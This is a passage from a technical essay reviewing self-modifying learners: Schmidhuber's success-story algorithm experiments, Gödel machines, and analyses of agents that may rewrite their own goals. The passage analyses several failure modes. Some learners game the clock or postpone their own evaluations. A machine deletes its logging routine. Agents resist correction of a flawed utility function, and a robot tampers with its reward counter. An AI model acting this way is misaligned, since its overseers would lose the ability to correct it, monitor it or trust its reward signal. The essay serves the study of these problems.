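Luck alone lets very few tags survive relative to the number of tests. Suppose that the learner's changes make no difference and that the reward between equally spaced tests is random. At the second test, the first tag survives with probability one half, because the newer stretch is equally likely to be better or worse than the older one. By a standard result about random walks, the expected number of earlier tags remaining after n tests is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 6.5 after a thousand tests and 13.4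 after a million.

The bigger problem is free riders, changes that survive without having helped. If reward per step rises steadily for any reason, each stretch has a higher rate than the one before it, so every tag survives, along with every change made in between. A large number of surviving changes is therefore evidence that reward has been accelerating, but much weaker evidence that any particular change contributed.

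### Runs with and without the test

As far as the reports show, no learner in the 1995 and 1997 experiments could reach the source of its reward. The experiments test whether SSA finds useful changes when the reward has not been tampered with, and they provide no evidence about a learner that could tamper with it.

Of these experiments, only the goal-sequence experiment of 1997 runs the same learner with and without SSA. In it, one powerful routine makes all the changes to the policy. The routine builds on Levin search, which tries out programs, giving each one running time in proportion to its probability and doubling the overall allowance whenever a round fails. This finds short, fast programs early. Schmidhuber and colleagues first tried Levin search alone in a maze of 39 by 38 fields, with an agent that could sense only whether the field ahead, to the left or to the right was free. After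 about 97 million steps, it found a shortest path, 127 steps long, using a program of four instructions. Two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also had no access to the agent's position, and neither reached the goal within a billion steps.

Plain Levin search learns nothing from one problem to the next. The adaptive version raises the probability of each instruction in a successful program. With a learning rate of 0.2, an instruction's probability could rise from 11.1 to 28.9 percent. This change helps if the next problem has a similar solution and hurts otherwise, so it is a good subject for a test that can undo changes.

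The agent had to find goals in a labyrinth of 23 by 23 fields, nearest first. The labyrinth had four goals for the first ten rounds, and the experimenters then added a fifth, a sixth and a seventh at ten-round intervals. The reward for reaching a goal was 1 divided by the length of the path. In one series the experimenters reset all probabilities whenever they added a goal, and in the other they let the agent keep what it had learned.

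| | Adaptive search alone | Adaptive search with SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in all 40 rounds, with resets | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Steps in all 40 rounds, without resets | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |
| Changes in force at the end, with resets | 377 | 61 |
| Changes in force at the end, without resets | 996 | 63 |

Levin search without any adaptation needed 39.4 million steps for just four of the 40 rounds, the first with each set of goals. Adaptive search with SSA but no resets needed 671,000 steps for the same four. For the last two rows, Schmidhuber and colleagues write that SSA keeps about 16 and 6 percent of all modifications, but the figures come from separate runs, so the 61 changes are not a subset of the 377. The comparison supports the conclusion that a learner with SSA ended up with far fewer changes in force and got through the same tasks faster.

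The first two rows compare each method at its best learning rate. The strongest result for SSA probably comes from the experimenters' test of every rate from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. With SSA, the learner solved all the tasks at all 95 rates within 100 million steps. Without SSA or resets, only small rates worked, and large ranges of rates failed on many goals. Being able to undo changes therefore helps protect a designer who doesn't know in advance how large a learner's changes to itself should be.

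In one case, after the learner solved the fifth goal, its policy strongly favored the simplest program for that goal, which has no jump instruction in the last position. The sixth goal needed a jump there. As time passed without enough reward, SSA undid recent changes until the chain held again, and jumps became more likely. In the series without resets, the first round with six goals took 85,000 steps with SSA and 192,000 without.

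Modifications that survived the test could also slow the learner later. In the final round with all seven goals, the learner with SSA took 4,728 steps if it had kept its knowledge from earlier goals, and 2,673 if the experimenters had reset it. Schmidhuber and colleagues blame "evolutionary ballast" from previous solutions. The old changes had sped up the search for acceptable programs, so they passed the test, but they then hindered the search for the best ones.

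### Runs with and without self-modification

The two 1995 experiments used a different control, in which Schmidhuber switched off the instructions that change probabilities. This removes self-modification altogether, so the results show the effect of the whole design but not how much of it came from the test.

In the thirty-variable writing task, both runs lasted a billion time steps. Without self-modification, the average reward stayed at about 1.41 out of a possible 30. With self-modification, it was 10.5 after ten million steps, 20.7 halfway through, and 23.7 and still rising at the end. The learner first got all 30 right after 286,918 rewards.

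Very few changes lasted. Of the roughly 45,800 that the learner made in the first two million steps, 49 were still in force afterwards. At the end, 185 changes were in force, made by 132 separate self-modification programs. By the rough count given earlier, luck alone would leave only about twenty survivors even after a billion tests, so chance does not explain the 132, though some of them may be free riders.

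Schmidhuber noticed that SSA rarely undid any changes except those made by the ten most recent surviving programs, and that once the stack had 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed extremely safe from being undone. He took this as support for a stack of limited size that drops its oldest records. The finding also bears on his reply to the luck objection, because a poor change that passes its early tests soon has better ones above it on the stack, and after that little except a new change by the learner itself will remove it.

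Progress came in bursts. The learner got 21 variables right at about step 109 million and did not beat that for nearly 100 million steps, almost as long as it had already been running. It then broke its record four times within 18 million steps. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 200 million would have concluded that the learner was stuck.

The maze task used a small grid of nine by six fields. The learner could step in four directions and sense whether the neighbouring fields were blocked. Reaching the goal earned 100 and put it back at the start. The shortest route takes 14 moves. Without self-modification the average trial took 12,637 time steps. With it, the average was down to 79.7 by the end of the run, including the time spent on tests, and the best single trial took 22. (Trial lengths are the safer measure here. The total reward that the report gives for the run without self-modification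 is ten times what trials of that length could have earned.)

Schmidhuber repeated the maze task with corrupted inputs. The learner's record reached 51 steps after 383 million time steps, then improved by only one step over the next 533 million. It then fell to 20 in 13 improvements within about 100 million time steps, and was 18 when the run ended. Noise greatly slowed the learner but didn't stop it, which is consistent with a test that relies on long averages.

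The 1997 function task became harder as the fifty-cell learner improved. Whenever reward had accelerated by more than a set threshold over the last two trials, the next, harder function became one percent more likely. After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the last function, the eighth power, almost perfectly. It had executed about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were in force at the end. The stack grew and shrank as the functions changed, because SSA removed modifications that fitted only the earlier functions. The claimed billionfold speed-up is relative to an estimate for random search. Schmidhuber and colleagues report no run of this learner without SSA.

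### Learners that change each other's task

A test that compares the present with the past is less reliable when the environment changes, and few environments change as much as one that contains other learners. Schmidhuber and colleagues summarise an experiment with two agents, A and B, in a space of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. Agent A has to find a key and open a door for B. B then has to go through, find a second key and open a second door, which clears the way to the goal. Neither agent gets any reward until one of them touches the goal. That agent then receives 5 and the other 3, so they have a reason to cooperate and a slight reason to compete.

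At first the agents reached the goal about once in 300,000 instruction cycles. Over 130,000 trials, or about a billion cycles, the average trial became 60 times shorter, which would put it at around 5,000 cycles. The factor of 60 is the mean of four simulations. Several versions of Q-learning failed at the task. Because both agents were changing, either could have kept a worthless change of its own while benefiting from the other's progress. The factor of 60 alone is not enough to tell how often that happened.

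A second experiment shows the free-rider problem more clearly. Three agents, each both predator and prey, chased one another, with a reward of 1 for a catch and −1 for being caught. One agent's gain is another's loss, so all three can't be doing better overall at the same time. Yet all three stacks tended to keep growing, which the criterion counts as a success story for each agent. Schmidhuber and colleagues explain that each agent collected a lot of negative reward and found changes after which it lost less and less. This is possible because each agent has its own tags, so each can show a rising reward rate measured from the low point after its own bad spell. The agents may well have become better hunters, as the experimenters report, but the growing stacks are not proof of it.

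### An outside test in harder mazes

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) reimplemented the 1990s design, a self-modifying learner with SSA, and compared it with a modern deep reinforcement learning network with a memory. The self-modifying learner was run in ten easy and ten difficult generated mazes of 13 by 13 fields, for lifetimes of 5 million and 80 million steps. Computation took no time in these runs, so the conditions were easier than Schmidhuber's. By the end, the learner earned reward at a little over 30 percent of the best possible rate in the easy mazes and 2 to 2.5 percent in the difficult ones. The deep reinforcement learning network reached about 70 percent in the easy mazes and 40 percent in the difficult ones.

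In the difficult mazes, the learner with SSA mostly acquired a preference for whichever single direction led best towards the goal. This preference raises the average, so SSA keeps it. The test can only keep or undo changes that the learner produces, and this learner produced few good ones after an early burst.

The same study also gave the self-modifying learner the deep network as a tool it could use and train. The combination earned 40 to 50 percent of the best possible rate in the difficult mazes and seldom got stuck in dead ends. But training the network did not put its old weights on the stack, because the designers reasoned that this kind of training already includes its own immediate evaluation. SSA therefore could not undo most of what the network learned, and its protection covered only the decisions about when and how to use the network.

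The researchers also plotted when the learner had made the changes still in force at the end of its life, and found a sharp peak at the very end. They call this a recency effect. The newest changes had gone through only a few tests, and SSA had not yet removed those that do not help in the long run. This does little damage while the learner keeps running, since later tests remove most of the unhelpful changes. It matters when a designer stops the learner and uses the final policy, which still contains these barely tested changes. Restoring the policy from a somewhat older tag would avoid most of the problem, but would lose any good changes made since then.

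## Setting the time of the test and the clock it uses

How thoroughly SSA tests a change depends on when it runs, and Schmidhuber let the learner partly decide that. In the 1995 design, the learner's first change to a probability starts a self-modification, and SSA does not run again until the learner draws the instruction EndSelfMod, which ends it. SSA then runs after every instruction until the learner starts another self-modification.

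The 1997 design gives the learner more influence over when the test happens. EndSelfMod now takes a number from one to six as its argument, and SSA waits until the learner has received that many further non-zero rewards before running the test. Until then IncProb has no effect, so the policy does not change. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that self-modifications can "temporarily protect the learner from performance evaluations".

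### Why the learner has a say

Schmidhuber gives two reasons for this. Rewards arrive after an unknown delay, and two changes may help only in combination. Suppose a shorter route to a goal runs through a side corridor and needs a left turn at the far end. A learner that only enters the corridor gets stuck, and one that only adds the turn leaves its old route. A test after each change would undo both.

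Late rewards are a serious problem in the 1995 design, because a change that has earned nothing by its first test fails it. In the thirty-variable task, a reward arrives every 1,000 time steps. At the start, EndSelfMod is one of 19 equally likely instructions, so the learner draws it after 19 instructions on average, or about 60 time steps. By this estimate, which is not Schmidhuber's, only about 6 percent of the early self-modifications were still in progress when a reward arrived. SSA would have undone the others immediately, however good they were. The learner could therefore benefit from learning to delay the test.

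Combined changes seem to have mattered less. After two million steps, most surviving self-modifications consisted of one or two changes, and the average at the end of the run was 1.4.

In 2011, Schmidhuber claimed that the method automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The experiments described so far give little support for this. Some surviving changes in the 1995 run altered the probability of EndSelfMod, but Schmidhuber doesn't report whether they made it rarer or whether they helped. In the goal-sequence experiment of 1997, the learner couldn't influence the timing, because SSA ran after every search.

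### How long the learner can wait

The probability floor of 0.001 limits the average delay. If p is the probability of EndSelfMod at each draw, it takes an average of 1/p draws to come up, which is at most 1/0.001 = 1,000. A single delay can be longer. The chance that EndSelfMod fails to come up in n draws is at most 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which is 37 percent for 1,000 draws, 0.7 percent for 5,000 and 0.0045 percent for 10,000.

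Drawing an instruction with three arguments takes four time steps in the 1995 system. The average delay is therefore at most about 4,000 steps, plus the time needed to save old probabilities. In a run with a million rewards, the learner receives about four rewards in that time. The floor on the probability of drawing EndSelfMod also makes the proposed circular stack safer than it first appears. To overwrite all 10,000 records within one self-modification, the learner would have to make more than 10,000 changes without drawing EndSelfMod, which could happen in at most about one self-modification in 22,000.

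During a delay, the learner acts on its new, untested probabilities. Schmidhuber's guarantee of rising reward rates explicitly excludes the time when a self-modification is open. A bad change can therefore do damage for a few thousand steps before SSA first tests it.

Waiting also has a drawback, because SSA counts time from the beginning of the self-modification. Suppose a learner has averaged 0.2 per step and a change halves this. If it waits 4,000 steps before drawing EndSelfMod, it loses 400 units of reward, and the low rate counts against the change at the test. SSA can also undo an earlier change that made EndSelfMod too rare, if the reward rate has fallen. But a learner that keeps earning at its old rate loses nothing by waiting, so this gives it no reason to test a useless but harmless change.

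In the thirty-variable task, the learner can read a copy of the clock, so it could in principle also open a self-modification just before a reward is due. Suppose rewards average 1.4, or 0.0014 per step, and the learner opens a self-modification 50 steps before a reward and closes it just afterwards. The reward rate since the change is then 1.4/50 = 0.028, twenty times the average, although the change has done nothing. This advantage doesn't last, because SSA runs again after every instruction. Just before the next reward, the rate has fallen to 1.4/1,050 = 0.00133, which is below the average, and SSA undoes the change.

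In the 1997 design, SSA runs its tests only when a reward arrives, so the stretches it compares begin and end with a reward, except for the one that starts at the learner's birth. This removes the advantage of starting just before a reward. The learner could still put off EndSelfMod until it had been lucky for a while, but SSA then waits for further rewards, which are new evidence that the learner could not select in this way.

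In the function experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the number of these rewards at five, whatever argument the learner drew, so the learner could neither lengthen the wait nor shorten it to a single reward. Five is still a small sample. The run took about 940 million instruction cycles for 100 million trials, so five rewards took fewer than 50 cycles on average. Because the count was fixed, the experiment also provides no evidence that a learner can find a good count for itself.

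### A learner that earns nothing

The 1997 countdown advances only when a non-zero reward arrives. Schmidhuber and colleagues do not discuss what happens if none does, but under the steps they print, the countdown would stop, SSA would not run, and IncProb would remain disabled. A learner whose latest changes had destroyed its ability to earn reward would be stuck with them, since neither SSA nor the learner itself could change the policy.

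The probability floor gives the learner a way out, because every sequence of instructions remains possible, but it may be far too slow. For the easiest function, x + y, the learner can get its reward with a single instruction, either Add(0, 1, 6) or Add(1, 0, 6). When all choices are equally likely, one of the two comes up about once in 1,200 draws. If the right instruction and all three of its arguments were at the floor, the chance would be 2 × 0.001<sup>4</sup>, or one in 500 billion. A single reward would then take, on average, about 500 times as many draws as the whole experiment contains, and SSA needs five rewards. This is an extreme case, because the learner would have to drive several program cells to their limits before it drew EndSelfMod.

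A learner gains no reward by postponing the test in this way. If it eventually earned five rewards, its reward rate since the last tag would be very low, and SSA would undo the changes. But the learner may not recover, or someone may stop the run and use a policy that SSA never tested. A designer could prevent both by also running SSA after a fixed number of time steps without reward. The 1995 design doesn't have this problem, because the timing of its tests doesn't depend on reward once the learner has drawn EndSelfMod.

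Taken literally, the printed steps also let a learner put off the test by repeating one instruction. They set the countdown whenever the learner executes EndSelfMod while an untested change is on top of the stack. The change is still there during the countdown, so a second EndSelfMod would start the count again. The program that Schmidhuber and colleagues ran probably ignored the repeats. At first, the learner drew EndSelfMod about once in seven instructions and needed hundreds of instructions for a correct answer. If every repeat had restarted the count, five rewards would almost never have arrived between restarts, and the learner could not have learned as it did.

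### What counts as time

SSA divides reward by time, so the designer also has to decide what takes time. Schmidhuber first tried measuring the learner's processor time, but found this somewhat unreliable, so he counted operations instead. In the 1995 experiments, any operation that has to go through all the probabilities of a program cell counts as one time step, such as choosing an instruction, choosing an argument, or saving or restoring old probabilities. All other computation counts as no time. Schmidhuber called this method somewhat inelegant, but argued that it kept the count roughly proportional to total processor time.

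| Experiments | What costs time | What is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 tasks | Choosing instructions and arguments, saving and restoring probabilities | Carrying out ordinary instructions |
| 1997 mazes | Forward steps and rotations | Jumps, in the published results |
| 2019 mazes | Moves in the maze | All computation, including training a neural network |

The 1995 count works because ordinary instructions such as Add and Mov all take very little time. But Schmidhuber suggested that, for larger problems, a single instruction could be a complex, slow program, such as a learning algorithm for neural networks. The count would then be a very inaccurate measure of time.

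Suppose a learner earns one unit of reward per 1,000 counted steps using simple instructions. It then discovers a slow instruction that counts as four steps but takes as long to run as 10,000. By using this instruction once per reward, the learner needs only 100 counted steps for each. SSA keeps the change because the learner now earns reward ten times faster by the step count, even though it has become about ten times slower in real time.

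The learner can increase its reward per counted step without write access to the clock, by moving work from operations that the clock counts to operations that it doesn't. It doesn't need to recognise that the clock omits some operations, because SSA favours any change that increases reward per counted step. One later research agent, by contrast, edited its own time limit.

In the 1997 design, an action can be a whole learning algorithm or a lengthy statistical analysis, and Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that time keeps passing while it runs. An algorithm that takes too long for what it contributes therefore lowers the reward rate, but only if the clock includes the algorithm's running time. In their maze experiments, they left the time taken by jump instructions out of the results, reasoning that a real robot's moves would take far longer. The omission is reasonable for a robot, since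 a learner could save very little time by replacing moves with jumps.

The omission was much larger in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, where no computation counted toward the learner's time. The researchers chose this to make the results easier to interpret and to compare with standard reinforcement learning. In the difficult mazes, every learner lived for the same number of time steps, but their running times differed greatly. Most runs of the plain self-modifying learner took 20 to 60 hours, while runs of the version that could also use and train a deep network took 20 to 25 days, about 8 to 30 times as long. By the end of its life, the second learner earned about 16 to 25 times as much reward per time step, so the two may have earned about the same reward per hour of computing.

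The second learner did not necessarily exploit the clock, since it trained its network less often than the deep network did when running alone. But because training took no time on the clock, SSA had no basis for undoing a change that made training more frequent without earning more reward. Treating computation as taking no time may be a good approximation for a robot that is waiting for orders, but the clock should include computation when it uses substantial resources.

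### A teacher who suspends the test

In the 1995 design, a teacher may also stop SSA from undoing changes. Schmidhuber describes this as a way to give the learner additional prior knowledge. It could be useful when the teacher knows that a drop in reward is temporary. He reports no experiment in which a teacher did this.

The guarantee no longer holds for a protected change, because it stays even if the learner has earned reward more slowly since making it. Later changes can lose the guarantee too, because SSA compares only the two most recent surviving self-modifications, which is enough only if all the earlier ones are in rising order of reward rate.

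Suppose a learner has earned 200 units of reward by time 1,000, when it makes change A. It earns another 300 by time 2,000, when the teacher protects A. The learner earns only 50 over the next 1,000 steps. The average since A is now 0.175 per step, below the lifetime average of 0.183, so SSA would normally undo A, but the teacher prevents this. At time 3,000 the learner makes change B, and it earns 180 over the following 1,000 steps.

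| Measured at time 4,000 | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since birth | 730 | 4,000 | 0.1825 |
| Since change A | 530 | 3,000 | 0.1767 |
| Since change B | 180 | 1,000 | 0.1800 |

SSA compares B with A and keeps B, because 0.1800 is more than 0.1767. Without A on the stack, SSA would have compared B with the lifetime average and undone B. By protecting A, the teacher has lowered the standard for B, perhaps without realizing it.

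The teacher's decision thus becomes part of the evaluation criterion. Schmidhuber thought it natural to treat the teacher as part of the learner's environment, at least when the teacher supplies inputs or affects the reward. The learner can act on its environment, so if its behaviour influences what the teacher thinks of its strategy, it also influences whether SSA may undo its changes.

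## Choosing whether the criterion itself may be rewritten

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber dropped the fixed top level of his 1990s learners. The Gödel machine can rewrite its *utility function*, the formula that gives each possible future a value, and even the procedure that approves its rewrites. But it makes a change only after proving that the change is better according to its current utility function.

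SSA tries out a change and measures the reward that follows. Schmidhuber uses proofs instead because the full value of a way of behaving becomes clear only at the end of the learner's life, so a learner that relied on complete trials could test just one. Proving what the outcome would be might take far less time.

### From axioms to a rewrite

The initial software has two parts that take turns. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, including one of the 1990s learners. The other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof, and the designer has to supply several kinds:

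- Hardware: how each operation changes the machine's storage.
- Reward and cost: what each input event is worth and what each operation costs. In a later paper also called *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber gives the example of two bits that only external inputs can change. Whenever both are 1, the total reward rises by 3.
- Environment: whatever the designer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. This may be very little, for example only that the responses follow some computable probability distribution.
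- Initial state: some or all of the machine's own starting code.
- Utility: the overall goal, typically the expected sum of rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life.

The designer also adds the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. From all these, the machine proceeds as follows:

1. The searcher runs *proof techniques*, programs that build up a proof line by line. They can add only an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines, or a dated record of what some part of storage contains, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
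2. A proof technique also places a candidate program in a variable called *switchprog*. This program could overwrite almost everything if it ran.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of a *target theorem*, which compares two futures from a time t<sub>1</sub> shortly ahead:

   u(state at t<sub>1</sub> with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t<sub>1</sub> with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the present utility function, and "state" covers both the machine and its environment. If switchbit is 1, switchprog runs. If it is 0, the machine keeps its software and continues searching. An instruction called *check()* tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. If it is, and there is still time before t<sub>1</sub>, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until t<sub>1</sub> has passed, and transfers control to switchprog. Nothing else in the initial software can do this.

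The proof only has to show which of the two futures is worth more, not how much each is worth. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If installing the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the machine may easily prove that the change is worthwhile.

Finding the proof takes the most computation. The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their probability, as Levin search does. A technique written in 50 bits could have a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>, and the searcher might then need about 10<sup>15</sup> times as many steps as the technique itself. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because this factor stays the same however hard the proof is. The machine could later install a better searcher, but it would have to find the first proof with the slow one. The 2005 version, *Completely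 Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, contains no experiments and leaves open which ready-made theorems a designer should add to make the search practical.

### What stays out of reach

Schmidhuber writes that the Gödel machine has no unmodifiable software. Two variables are still protected, because only the hardware or the environment can set them.

| Part of the machine | What can write it at first | Can an approved switchprog rewrite it? |
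|---|---|---|
| Clock | The hardware | No |
| Inputs, including rewards | The environment, when the machine asks for an input | No |
| Current proof and switchprog | Proof techniques | Yes |
| switchbit | Only check() | Yes |
| Axioms, utility function, proof searcher and check() | Nothing | Yes |

The clock and the source of reward are therefore about as well protected as in 1995, but the acceptance test is less protected. The design also has no stack of earlier versions, so a rewrite is final unless the new software includes a way to undo it.

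The claim about unmodifiable software also depends on what counts as hardware. Schmidhuber allows an ordinary computer to emulate the machine's hardware with a program that the machine cannot change. That program would do much the same job as the 1995 interpreter.

The protection covers only writes from inside the program. Schmidhuber sees no reason why a Gödel machine should not extend its own hardware. If it had a hundred years to live, it might prove that spending ten of them building a faster computer would be worthwhile. A machine that can build computers can presumably also reach the circuits that hold its own clock and inputs. This is the environmental embedding that Amodei and colleagues describe. Orseau and Ring (2012) had already made a similar point in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* about an agent's memory, which its environment can modify.

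### Why a bogus goal fails the test

Schmidhuber argues that the machine cannot replace its utility function with one that gives enormous rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove the replacement useful according to the present function. The new rewards don't count in that proof. Only what would happen after the switch counts, as measured by the present function, and a machine that no longer had to do anything for its rewards would presumably do little that scores well on that measure.

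Some replacements could pass. For example, the machine could adopt a formula that gives the same values in half the computing time and use the time saved to earn more reward. It might also add theorems it has already proved to its axioms, which would shorten later proofs.

The rule also has to cover later rewrites, since the first rewrite may replace the rule itself. Schmidhuber's target theorem covers them by comparing whole futures. If the new software's approval procedure let bad changes through, the reward lost through those changes would count against the first rewrite.

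The *global optimality theorem* extends this reasoning to changes the machine has not yet found. If the utility function can be written as a formula and the axioms are consistent, executing an approved switchprog is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is that leaving switchbit at 0 means continuing to search, so the value of that option already includes every later change the searcher would find.

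Suppose the machine expects a total reward of 120 if it goes on searching, because a large improvement is probably close. It then rejects a change that would bring the total to 110, even if it would earn only 100 by never changing. If the searcher is instead so poor that it will find nothing else, the expected total without the change is 100, and the machine accepts the same change. A change is therefore "globally optimal" if it is expected to earn more than continuing with the present searcher, so smaller improvements qualify when the searcher is worse.

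Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may make any change that it can prove does not reduce utility, as defined by its utility function. If the designer wants the machine to keep a log of its actions but has not given the log any value in that function, the machine may delete the logging routine once it proves that doing so does not reduce utility. Under the strict version, it could still delete the routine if doing so saved time.

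### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Schmidhuber acknowledges that Gödel's results limit the machine. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine may have to ignore some improvements because it could never prove their value, even with unlimited computing power. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove any target theorem. With limited time and storage, it must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long to find. SSA doesn't require proof, so it would keep a change that raised reward for reasons nobody could prove.

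Another difficulty arises when the new software will itself use proofs to decide what to change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle*, named this the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem. To trust such a successor, the agent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent would need to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false theorem. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself in general. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a resulting dilemma. If the agent's methods for reasoning about itself are too powerful, they become inconsistent and the agent may make obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it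 cannot approve obviously good ones. Schmidhuber claims that one proof takes care of all later changes, but this dilemma makes that much harder to achieve than he suggests. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

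### Proofs from false axioms

The optimality theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. Suppose a designer includes the axiom that a certain corridor is always open. A machine that reaches its goal through this corridor might prove that it should delete its slow map-making routine. If someone later locks the corridor, the machine can no longer look for another route. SSA would detect the drop in reward and restore the routine from its stack, but the Gödel machine has no stack.

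Worse, the machine could derive a contradiction. It can turn its inputs into lines of a proof, so it might record that the corridor is closed while its axioms still imply that it is open. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any switchprog, including one that installs a bogus utility function. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some problems of this kind. If the axiom gives the corridor a 99 percent chance of being open, a closed corridor would be unlikely but wouldn't contradict the axiom.

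Schmidhuber also considers letting a teacher help, with axioms stating that certain marked inputs are theorems the machine may use without proof. He writes that such help "may be dangerous" but can greatly speed up the search. A single false theorem could make every rewrite provable, so anyone who controls the marked inputs can in effect rewrite all of the software. Even the machine's own problem solver, which chooses outputs without needing a proof, could gain this control if some of those outputs influence what arrives on the teacher's channel.

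### Three ways to value a change of goal

The rule that the old criterion judges the new one doesn't depend on formal proofs. According to Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to keep its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. Their *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, published five years before the paper on reward tampering, works out when this argument holds.

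In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published work on agents that can change their own code. As they explain in a sequel, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment in their first model could read the agent's code but not alter it. Everitt and colleagues say that Orseau and Ring had already discussed an equivalent of the valuation method that keeps goals stable.

In the 2016 model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any such modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real agent could do. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount factor. The model compares three kinds of agent, which differ in how they calculate the value of an action:

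- Hedonistic: Q<sup>he</sup> = E[u<sub>t+1</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γV<sup>he,π</sup>(h<sub>t</sub>)]
- Ignorant: Q<sup>ig</sup> = E[u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γV<sup>ig,π</sup>(h<sub>t</sub>)]
- Realistic: Q<sup>re</sup> = E[u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γV<sup>re,π<sub>t+1</sub></sup>(h<sub>t</sub>)]

E is the expected value, h<sub>t</sub> is the history up to step t, excluding self-modifications, and V is the value of the rest of the future. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then, u<sub>t+1</sub>. The ignorant and realistic agents score the entire future with their current one, u<sub>t</sub>. The ignorant agent also assumes that its current policy π will keep choosing its actions, whereas the realistic agent uses π<sub>t+1</sub>, the policy it will actually have.

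For example, suppose a robot's utility is the number on a counter that records delivered parcels. If the robot keeps this utility function, it will deliver 10 parcels. It can also switch to a function that always returns 100, but then it would have no reason to deliver anything, and the counter would stay at 0. The example ignores discounting for simplicity.

| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice | Parcels delivered |
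|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Switches | 0 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 0 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps | 10 |

The ignorant agent gives switching a value of 10 because it expects to go on delivering parcels whatever its utility function is. It is therefore indifferent to switching.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. It is optimal for the hedonistic agent to always choose the utility function that equals 1 in every situation, which gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts chooses actions that are just as good according to the *original* utility function.

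The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some input. The agent gives every input some chance of occurring, so this bad action lowers the value of choosing that successor. The agent therefore chooses a successor without the flaw, which has a higher value. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor may still have a terrible plan for a situation it will never be in.

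Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. This result is limited, because the ignorant agent also has such a policy and may still wreck itself. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent chooses between equally good options.

A Gödel machine resembles the realistic agent because its target theorem uses the present utility function and accounts for how the new software will behave. The main difference is that the Gödel machine needs a proof, whereas the realistic agent calculates expected values correctly without one.

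### When keeping the goal fails or does harm

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the environment does not react to the modification itself. Orseau and Ring's first model allowed such reactions, because the environment could read the agent's code. Suppose another company can read the robot's code and offers to deliver 20 parcels for it, but only once the robot has adopted a different utility function. Under the present function, keeping that function is worth 10 and switching is worth 20, so the realistic robot switches and gives up its goal. A Gödel machine would do the same if it could prove that the offer was genuine. Letting the old criterion judge the new one therefore doesn't guarantee that the goal survives, because the agent will give up the goal when doing so serves it better than keeping it.

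The theorem also assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops this assumption and finds that an agent that optimises imperfectly may lose value exponentially over time if it can modify itself. For example, suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per step, γ is 0.9, and the agent settles for any plan whose value is within 0.1 of the best. Viewed from the first step, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1, so the agent may choose a successor that does nothing useful from step 45 onwards. An agent that could not modify itself would still look for a plan within 0.1 of the best when it reached step 45, and its future rewards would again be worth up to 10.

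Even when the goal does survive, the designer may regret it. Everitt and colleagues list three problems with realistic agents:

- Correction. If the designer made a mistake in the utility function, the agent resists having it fixed. Suppose the robot's designer forgot to penalise broken parcels and wants to install a corrected function, under which the robot would work more carefully and deliver only 6. According to the present function, this is a loss of 4.
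- Learning what to value. Some designs let the utility function change as the agent finds out more about what people want. A realistic agent may prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns.
- Exploration. An agent may need to try unpromising actions now and then in order to discover that its model of the world is wrong. If these actions lower expected utility according to the model it has, the agent may remove the routine that makes it try them.

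The learners of the 1990s didn't have the first problem in this form. The 1995 learner didn't calculate what it would lose if the criterion changed, so it had no incentive to prevent its designer from changing it.

### Leaving the goal alone and seizing the inputs

The parcel robot can also leave its utility function unchanged and tamper with the counter until it shows 50. The realistic robot values this at 50, compared with 10 for delivering parcels and 0 for switching utility functions, so it tampers with the counter. This is consistent with its original goal, which the designer defined as a high number on the counter.

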